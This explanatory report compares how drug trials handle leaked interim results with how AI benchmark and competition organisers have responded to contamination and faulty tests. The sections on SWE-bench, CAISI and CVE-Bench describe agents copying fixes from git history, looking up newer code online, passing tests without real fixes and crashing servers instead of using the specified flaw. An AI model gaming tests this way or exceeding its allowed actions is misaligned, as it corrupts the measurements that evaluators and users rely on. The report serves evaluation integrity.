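Trial statisticians have since proposed that researchers write a performance standards document before a trial starts. It would set targets for measures such as adherence and follow-up, and state what to do if performance falls below a minimum. After a breach, the researchers could compare the trial's performance with these standards and detect harm to the trial earlier.

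### Who should see results that a regulator needs

Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets still support data access plans like the one in LIGHT. They want a small, named team at the sponsor to see the interim results, agree to keep them confidential and prepare the application. A framework that Nissen presented also covers record-keeping and technical limits on access, according to Pink Sheet's *The Nissen/Fleming Solution For ‘Firewalled’ CV Data Disclosures*.

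In an editorial published with the LIGHT results, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty went further and suggested that monitoring committees might report interim results directly to the FDA, bypassing the sponsor, according to Healio's *CV safety of obesity drug still unknown after early trial termination* (2016). This would have prevented the LIGHT leak, but a company would have to apply for approval without seeing key evidence about its own drug.

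Participants at an FDA meeting in August 2014 agreed that announcing only that a drug had passed would not endanger the rest of a trial but that publishing a hazard ratio could, according to BioCentury's *FDA discusses interim disclosure in CV outcomes trials* (2014). A pass still reveals something about the result. For example, anyone who knew LIGHT's plan could work out from the approval that the observed ratio was probably no higher than about 1.31. That reveals much less than a ratio of 0.59, which suggests a benefit.

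Pooled results can reveal even more. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets give the example of a cancer trial in which doctors expect 15 percent of untreated patients to survive for two years. If the two groups are equal in size and 25 percent of all patients survive that long, survival on the drug must be about 35 percent, assuming the doctors are right about untreated patients.

### CANVAS changes its plan

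The CANVAS trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug made by Janssen, was unblinded as part of the approval process. Janssen wanted to use the trial's interim results to show that the drug was safe enough for the heart. An FDA advisory panel voted 10 to 5 for approval, although several members doubted that a single trial could provide evidence both before and after approval, according to Pink Sheet.

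The trial had 4,330 patients, and researchers originally planned to expand it to test whether the drug protects the heart. *SGLT2 inhibitors in T2D and associated comorbidities* explains that the public disclosure ended that plan. Researchers instead started a second trial, CANVAS-R, with about 5,800 new patients, and combined the two. *Canagliflozin and Heart Failure in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that both trials were to close together after at least 688 cardiovascular events.

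The new plan also had to account for the results people had already seen. The last unblinding was on 20 November 2012. According to *The CANVAS Program*, the main safety test used all the data, while the tests for deaths excluded everything CANVAS had recorded before that date. *SGLT2 inhibitors in T2D and associated comorbidities* says the combined analysis excluded all the earlier events. The first account is probably right, because it is more specific about which data each test used.

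If so, the main test was less independent than the tests for deaths, because its planners could already know part of its result. Keeping the early events may not have helped the drug, though. *Comprehensive review of SGLT2 inhibitors’ efficacy through their diuretic mode of action* reports that an early safety analysis that included CANVAS data showed more strokes on canagliflozin, with a hazard ratio of 1.46 and a wide interval from 0.83 to 2.58. If the other early events followed the same pattern, including them made the test harder to pass.

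*Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter 2 Inhibitors and Heart Failure* reports that, in the final results, 26.9 patients per 1,000 per year had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease on canagliflozin, about 15 percent fewer than the 31.5 on placebo. CANVAS could still support a confirmatory claim because most of its patients joined after the disclosure and the researchers changed the plan long before the final results. LIGHT had no second group of patients, and its plan depended on the interim results staying secret until the end.

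### Why trials keep patients in their original groups

The main analysis of a randomized trial usually compares the full groups as assigned, even if some patients stopped taking the drug. Dropping those patients can destroy the balance that randomization created.

LIGHT's plan required patients to stop taking their pills after 16 weeks if they had lost less than 2 percent of their weight or had a sustained rise in blood pressure. This removed 44 percent of the placebo group and 17.8 percent of the Contrave group from treatment. An analysis limited to patients still taking their pills would compare people who had lost weight on a placebo with people who had lost weight on Contrave. Those on the placebo may well have been more disciplined or healthier to begin with.

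In the first quarter of the trial, the full placebo group had 59 events and the full Contrave group had 35. Of these, 30 and 23 respectively occurred during treatment or shortly afterwards, so much of the apparent benefit came from patients who had stopped their assigned treatment. Among those patients, 12 in the placebo group had died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 1 in the Contrave group.

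Keeping everyone in the analysis is cautious when researchers want to show that a drug works, because patients who stop taking it dilute its effect. But the same dilution can hide harm when researchers want to show that the drug is safe. Nissen and colleagues therefore say that a safety trial with many dropouts needs both analyses.

If inspectors find that a hospital invented its records, the trial can remove all of that hospital's patients without undoing the random assignment of treatments at the other hospitals. As with a leaked batch, the reason for the exclusion must have nothing to do with the results.

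Fabricated data from a single centre can change the result of even a large trial. Suppose one of LIGHT's 266 centres had invented its records and supplied six of the 59 early placebo events and none of the Contrave events. Without that centre, there would be 53 placebo events and 35 Contrave events. The hazard ratio would rise from 0.59 to about 0.66 and the upper end of its confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.01, so the benefit would no longer be statistically significant.

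Some published results are even closer to the threshold for statistical significance. ARISTOTLE compared the blood thinners apixaban and warfarin in 18,201 patients. *Comparison of oral anticoagulants for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* gives the trial's hazard ratio for death as 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.99, where 1 would mean no difference. The interval for strokes and related clots, from 0.66 to 0.95, ends further from 1. If investigators have to exclude a hospital, they should report each result with and without its data, since the exclusion could overturn one finding but not another.

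### When someone learns what one patient is taking

In an emergency, a doctor sometimes has to find out which treatment a trial patient is receiving. Under SPIRIT, a standard checklist for trial plans, the plan should state who is blinded, and when and how someone may reveal a patient's treatment. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* reproduces these items.

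An accidental disclosure, such as an email sent to the wrong doctor, needs a similar record of when it happened, who learned what, and whether that person also judges the patient's outcomes. If so, someone who is still blinded can take over judging them.

Patients whose blinding is broken should normally stay in the main analysis. Doctors are most likely to break the blinding for patients who are doing badly, so removing unblinded patients could make a harmful drug look safe. Researchers can repeat the analysis without them to see whether the result changes.

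People may also guess the treatment without any leak. In LIGHT, nausea led 7.5 percent of the Contrave group to stop taking their pills, compared with 0.5 percent of the placebo group, so a doctor could reasonably guess that a nauseous patient was on Contrave. A separate blinded committee decided which events counted as heart attacks or strokes. This protected the classification of events from doctors' guesses, but those guesses could still affect how doctors treated their patients.

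### What AI evaluators can borrow from trials

The LIGHT leak could distort the trial only by changing what people did next, for example if patients on placebo switched to the real drug, because it didn't reveal which patients would have a heart attack. A leaked answer key, however, can raise a model's score directly, even if everyone involved behaves perfectly. The run itself may look normal, so performance standards are of little use after such a leak.

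The first LIGHT result remained usable because the trial had obtained it before the public release. An AI evaluator who discovers a leak after a run can't assume that the run's result is still usable, because the model may have trained on the items months earlier.

The resemblance to trials is much closer if a partial score leaks. Suppose the evaluator with 400 items tells the developer how the model did on the first four batches. The developer could then ask for a pause, replace the model or argue for a different scoring rule. LIGHT had the same problem, and the same protection works here. Only a short list of people may see results before the end, and a record is kept of who opened them. Neither the developer nor the person who can change the analysis should be on the list.

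Evaluators can often do without interim results. Trials need them because patients may be dying, but test items don't need protection. The evaluator can store the answers and calculate the scores only when the run is complete, which also avoids the extra false positives that come from checking results repeatedly. An evaluation of agents that can act on real computer systems still needs someone to watch for harm, as the July 2026 break-in during a cyber evaluation showed. That person needs to see the transcripts and be able to stop the run, but doesn't need to see the scores.

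The biggest practical difference between trials and evaluations is how hard they are to redo. A new heart safety trial of Contrave would have meant recruiting thousands of patients and waiting for years, while an evaluator may be able to write 50 new items in a few weeks. Evaluators usually lose less by starting again, which is a good reason for them to be stricter than trial investigators about voiding a compromised test.

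CANVAS is a useful model for an evaluator who can add new items but doesn't want to discard the old ones. The evaluator could commit to a new plan that tests the claim on the new items alone and reports the combined score separately. This is stricter than the main CANVAS safety test, but sensible, because old items with leaked answers can bias the combined score no matter how many new ones the evaluator adds.

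The rule of keeping patients in their original groups protects a comparison between two randomized groups. It doesn't apply directly to the 400-item evaluation, which has a single model and no groups, so deciding to drop a leaked batch without seeing the outcomes doesn't upset any balance between groups.

The most useful trial practice for AI evaluators to copy may be deciding in advance who makes the final decision to stop. The SPIRIT items reproduced in *Dissemination and Implementation of a Community Health Worker Intervention* call for researchers to name who will see interim results and who makes the final decision to end the trial. In LIGHT, the academic leaders had the authority to recommend ending the trial and to publish results that the sponsors had left out. An AI evaluator who depends on a developer for access to the model, and perhaps for money, should get the same authority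 in writing before the run.

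## What benchmark and competition organisers have done after a compromise

Nobody can end the use of a public benchmark the way a sponsor can end a drug trial. Its makers can take down their leaderboard and a developer can stop quoting its scores, but anyone with a copy of the test can keep running it. The response to a leak therefore depends on who is responding. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two programming benchmarks, have prompted several different responses within about a year.

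### OpenAI gives up SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task gives a model a problem report from an open-source software project and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a code change, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it and wants other developers to stop too.

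The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models were causing the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the description left out, such as the name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

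These faults lower a model's score because the tests reject correct answers, whereas leaked solutions raise it.

The 59.4 percent is also a share of only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as a share of the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting most correct answers.

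If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. A best score of 80.9 percent would then be close to that maximum, which would explain the slowdown even if there had been no leak.

Dropping the 82 faulty tasks and rescoring every model would be a mistake. OpenAI looked for faults only among tasks that a model had often failed, so the dropped tasks would be mostly failures. A model with 405 correct answers out of 500 would rise from 81 to almost 97 percent if it had failed all 82. Dropping a batch because of its score creates the same bias. A fair clean subset would need an audit that also covered the tasks models usually pass.

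### The evidence that solutions had leaked

OpenAI tested for leaks separately. It had already noticed that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. If the model solved all 31 tasks only because of such information, the leaks raised its score by 6.2 points.

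To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. When given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix down to the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the solutions. It is much weaker evidence of how much the leaks raised scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks affected. GPT-5 also had access to the correct fix while asking the questions, but OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the published examples.

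A faulty test can make a leak more useful to a model. When a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem from scratch.

OpenAI's decision applied only to its own reporting and withdrew no published scores. The SWE-bench organisers kept their leaderboard online. They still say the 500 tasks have clear descriptions and correct tests, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit.

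### The git-history loophole

An earlier SWE-bench leak let agents copy the real fix during a run. Git, which most software projects use to record changes, keeps every version of the code. The SWE-bench organisers had tried to delete everything after the version the model was supposed to fix, but their deletion code missed some of it, so an agent could list the later changes and find the fix.

After users discovered the loophole in 2025, the organisers released new versions of the test environment without the later history. One team member said the bug had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. A critic replied that the team had described its own search as quick and preliminary, and that it had no automatic way to check old runs.

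The SWE-bench project stores the logs of leaderboard entries publicly, so outsiders didn't have to trust either side to settle this. As CAISI points out, the logs let people assess how the loophole had affected the rankings. Without them, the organisers would have had to rerun every entry or leave the doubt unresolved.

CAISI searched its own logs for five models, each of which had attempted 498 of the tasks once, and found none that had copied a fix from the git history. NIST, which houses CAISI, reports that the search did find other shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 looked up newer code online in two successful attempts, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. Counting these attempts as failures would lower o3's score by 0.4 percentage points and o4-mini's by 1.

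These figures support the organisers' reassurance for those five models, but the reassurance didn't hold for every later model. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4 percent. Researchers then found that the model had read the history to copy the answer in 122 of its 500 runs (24.4 percent). The corrected score was 76.2 percent.

The correction is much smaller than the share of affected runs. If all 122 runs had passed and the correction had counted them all as failures, the score would have fallen to 57 percent. It fell by only 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, so the model must still have received credit for many tasks on which it had looked at the answer. Readers need to know how those tasks were scored, because a rerun without the loophole and a penalty for cheating estimate different things.

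Stored answers also let organisers correct a bad grader. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench tasks and found 345 patches that had passed without solving the problem. The corrections affected 24.4 percent of entries on the Verified leaderboard and caused 11 changes in rank. Nobody had to query a model again, because the patches hadn't changed.

### Artificial Analysis replaces SWE-Bench Pro

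When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that developers were already switching and that the center would use the new benchmark for its public dashboard. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500, all in Python.

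In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied solutions from a project's history. SWE-bench had the same kind of loophole, but this time the evaluator replaced the whole test.

The replacement was DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems from the company Datacurve. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE draws on private code to reduce the risk that models have trained on the answers. Its instructions are shorter than those in SWE-Bench Pro.

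The ranking changed considerably. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and just behind Claude Code with Fable 5, at 77.

It is possible to work out where the 11 points came from. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German description of a version that still included DeepSWE, defines the index as the plain average of three tests. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. If the index already used this average before the switch, its other two scores must have added up to

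3 × 65 − 31 = 164

and its DeepSWE score must have been about

3 × 76 − 164 = 64

Codex therefore gained about 33 points on one component. Removing copied solutions can't explain that gain, because copying would have raised its old score. DeepSWE evidently suits this agent better, perhaps because it tests somewhat different skills or because the old tests rejected correct answers. The new ranking may well be more accurate, but the change in rank doesn't measure how much any agent had cheated.

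The new test is also much smaller. For a score of 64 percent on 113 problems, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points, which adds about 3 points of uncertainty to the index. Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 is well within that margin.

Artificial Analysis soon replaced DeepSWE too. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1 of the index, which uses FrontierCode-AA instead and newer versions of the other two tests. If a developer's score changes between versions, the cause may be an improved agent or just the different tests. An evaluator who replaces a benchmark can reduce this ambiguity by running the old and new tests on the same agents for a while and publishing both sets of scores.

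### SWE-Bench Pro fails OpenAI's audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. A program flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of all 731. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the total.

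The engineers formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the official solution before they looked at the program's analysis. This is a sensible way to keep the analysis from influencing their opinion, but they knew that every task they reviewed was already under suspicion.

Some of these faults made tasks too easy, unlike those counted in the earlier audit. Low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, were the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark according to the first review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

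Judging by the published figures, the best model passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3 percent is about 587 tasks, but only 531 are left after removing the 200 broken ones, so it must have passed at least 56 of those 200. Low-coverage tests account for about 30 of the broken tasks, so at least 26 passes came from tasks with another main fault, such as overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions. With the engineers' figures, the minimum is 36. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, and a model that had memorized the original code would also find such tasks easier. The audit wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations.

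OpenAI didn't recommend another existing benchmark this time. It called for new ones written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

### Publishing the score with a footnote

Developers can also keep reporting a suspect benchmark and disclose the problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives two examples. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorization. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks.

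A footnote does the developer little harm, since the high score stays at the top of the announcement. It is most useful if it includes the number of flagged tasks and the score without them. If it warns only that memorization may have occurred, readers know to distrust the score, but not by how much.

Internal benchmarks are harder to judge. A private test is less likely to leak to other developers, but only the company that benefits from the score can check for a leak. The GPT-5.5 announcement also reported 73.1 percent on a new internal programming test, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with a score on its own CursorBench.

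### Restarting a competition

Competition organisers have more power than benchmark makers because they set the rules and award the prizes. In 2018, Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, ran a contest to predict how much customers of Google's online merchandise shop would spend. After a leak, Kaggle restarted the contest with new data and a new target, which was spending from 1 December 2018 to 31 January 2019.

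Future purchases were a particularly good replacement target because they hadn't happened when entrants submitted their predictions, so nobody could leak them. Kaggle could let the same people compete again without identifying who had used the original leak. However, everyone had to wait for the results, and entrants in the restarted contest faced a slightly different prediction problem, since December is an unusual month for a shop.

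The method works only if the answers will become known later, as with forecasts of sales or weather. It does not suit a mathematics test whose solutions already exist.

### FrontierMath and the developer who paid for it

In the case of FrontierMath, an AI developer had access to a benchmark's problems, but no leak was established. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had mathematicians write very hard problems for the benchmark. OpenAI paid for the work, but the public learned this only in December 2024, when the company announced a striking score for its o3 model on the benchmark. Epoch AI then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. The two organisations had verbally agreed that OpenAI wouldn't train on them.

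Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise, and owning the files doesn't prove that it trained on them. But access alone means the benchmark is no longer held out for OpenAI, because its staff could tune a system towards the problems without putting any of them in the training data. The agreement was also verbal, so outsiders have no exact text to check.

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold a separate set of problems from OpenAI, which allows the same kind of comparison as a set of new items. It also conceded that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. An organiser can avoid this dispute by publishing a list of everyone with access before the first score comes out.

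### Rules written before the leak

The evaluators made most of these decisions after seeing the scores, but CAISI now includes part of its rule in the task instructions. On CVE-Bench, agents had crashed servers without using the security flaw under test, and CAISI now tells them in the instructions that such an attempt will count as a failure.

The earlier instructions were too loose, because they didn't require the agent to use the specified flaw, and too strict, because they banned it from looking up any further details online. CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code, as human researchers would, so the new rule allows that and bans published attack code. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

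A rule like this covers cheating by the agent. An organiser needs a separate rule for leaks to developers. It should state who decides, how quickly, and whether old scores stay on the leaderboard. Scale AI provides a partial model for handling old scores. Its *Coding* leaderboard, based on 1,000 prompts, is still online with the label "Deprecated (as of March 2025)", so readers can look up an old score and see that they shouldn't use it for a new comparison.

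### Should organisers retire a benchmark or add a warning?

Epoch AI has kept *SWE-bench Verified* in its collection but labels it "Flawed". It runs 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own computers.

The main argument for keeping a benchmark is that researchers who study progress over several years need the same test throughout, because a change of test can look like a change in ability. Even a damaged test can reveal that an agent has stopped working after a software update. Switching can also replace known faults with ones that nobody has measured yet, as it did for evaluators who moved to SWE-Bench Pro.

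The main argument for retiring a compromised benchmark is that people read the score but not the warning. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model without ever visiting the page with the warning. The example is plausible, since Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model.

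A warning also doesn't make the comparison between leading models reliable. Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a difference of two or three points could reflect a few faulty tests or memorized fixes. Weaker models' scores may be affected too, because a small model can also be trained on leaked solutions.

The best choice is to stop using a compromised benchmark for new claims about leading models, but to keep the old results and logs, with a prominent warning. Scale AI does something close to this with its deprecated leaderboard. Deleting the results would make earlier claims impossible to check, and continuing to rank new models would rely too much on readers heeding the warning.

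### When a developer judges a test that its rivals use

OpenAI had an interest in whether people kept using SWE-bench Verified, which it asked everyone to abandon. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those that publish their models. METR (2026) notes that models from its competitor Anthropic had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history.

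The second audit raises a similar concern. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, far below its results on the other tests. OpenAI retracted its recommendation soon afterwards.

There is also good evidence against a purely strategic explanation. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified, and it used its own GPT-5.2 as the first example of a contaminated model. In the second case, it had to admit that its February advice was wrong. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't sell a competing coding model, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro a month earlier for a different reason.

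OpenAI's motives matter less if outsiders can repeat the audit. The published examples are detailed enough to check, and they show real faults. But as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't release its verdict on each task of SWE-Bench Pro, so outsiders can't calculate their own scores on the sound tasks or tell whether the faulty ones hurt some developers more than others. A developer that wants others to abandon a test should publish those verdicts, or give them to an independent reviewer if the tasks are secret.

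### Ganhotra's call for an audit trail

Ganhotra's article, dated November 2026 and accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a simple norm: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with:

- the results of a manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed
- any details that the hidden tests require but the instructions leave out
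- the steps taken to limit leaks, and the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The same standard would apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) scores papers from 0 to 1 on how much they reveal about their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. Ghaderi did the scoring alone in a single pass, so the exact figures are tentative.

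None of the eight papers on agents fully identified the test environment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, like the hash of a sealed file. Without one, a reader can't verify whether a SWE-bench score comes from the old environment, where the agent could find the fix in the git history, or the repaired one.

Publishing an audit trail can leak answers, because a list of the details that hidden tests require is a partial answer key that any developer can train on. This matters little for SWE-bench Verified, where the fixes have been public for years, but it could ruin a secret benchmark. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret. An organiser could also keep the full audit confidential, let an outside reviewer read it, and publish it once the items are no longer in use.

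As a safeguard for Ganhotra's second score, the organiser should choose the cleaner part of the benchmark before seeing any scores and use it for every entry.

The proposal would let readers see which checks someone had made and repeat some of them, which is more than most leaderboard scores allow today. It wouldn't settle whether a particular model had trained on the answers.

### The responses compared

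| Case and response | Trigger | Evidence | Who decided | What they withdrew | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: retirement | Slow progress, and GPT-5.2 passing near-impossible tasks | Faults in 82 of 138 audited tasks; separately, recited fixes | OpenAI, for its own reporting | Its use of the benchmark | Stayed online |
| SWE-bench Verified: warning | Known faults | Epoch AI's review | Epoch AI | Nothing | Stayed online, labelled "Flawed" |
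| SWE-bench: repair and re-examination | Agents could read later code | Public logs | SWE-bench organisers; outsiders checked the logs | The old test environment | Outsiders could reassess them |
| IQuest-Coder-V1: adjusted score | The model read later code | 24.4% of its runs | Not established here | The original claim | 81.4% became 76.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: substitution | Models copied solutions | Solutions found in project histories | Artificial Analysis | One component of its index | Recalculated with DeepSWE |
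| SWE-Bench Pro: retraction | A rapid rise in scores | 200 or 249 broken tasks out of 731 | OpenAI | Its recommendation | Stayed online |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7: disclosure | Signs of memorization | Developers' own checks | OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing | Published with a note |
| Google merchandise contest: restart | A leak | Known to the organiser | Kaggle | The original data and target | A new contest decided the result |
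| FrontierMath: held-back set | OpenAI's funding and access became public | Epoch AI's confirmation | Epoch AI | Nothing | Stayed online, with doubts about independence |
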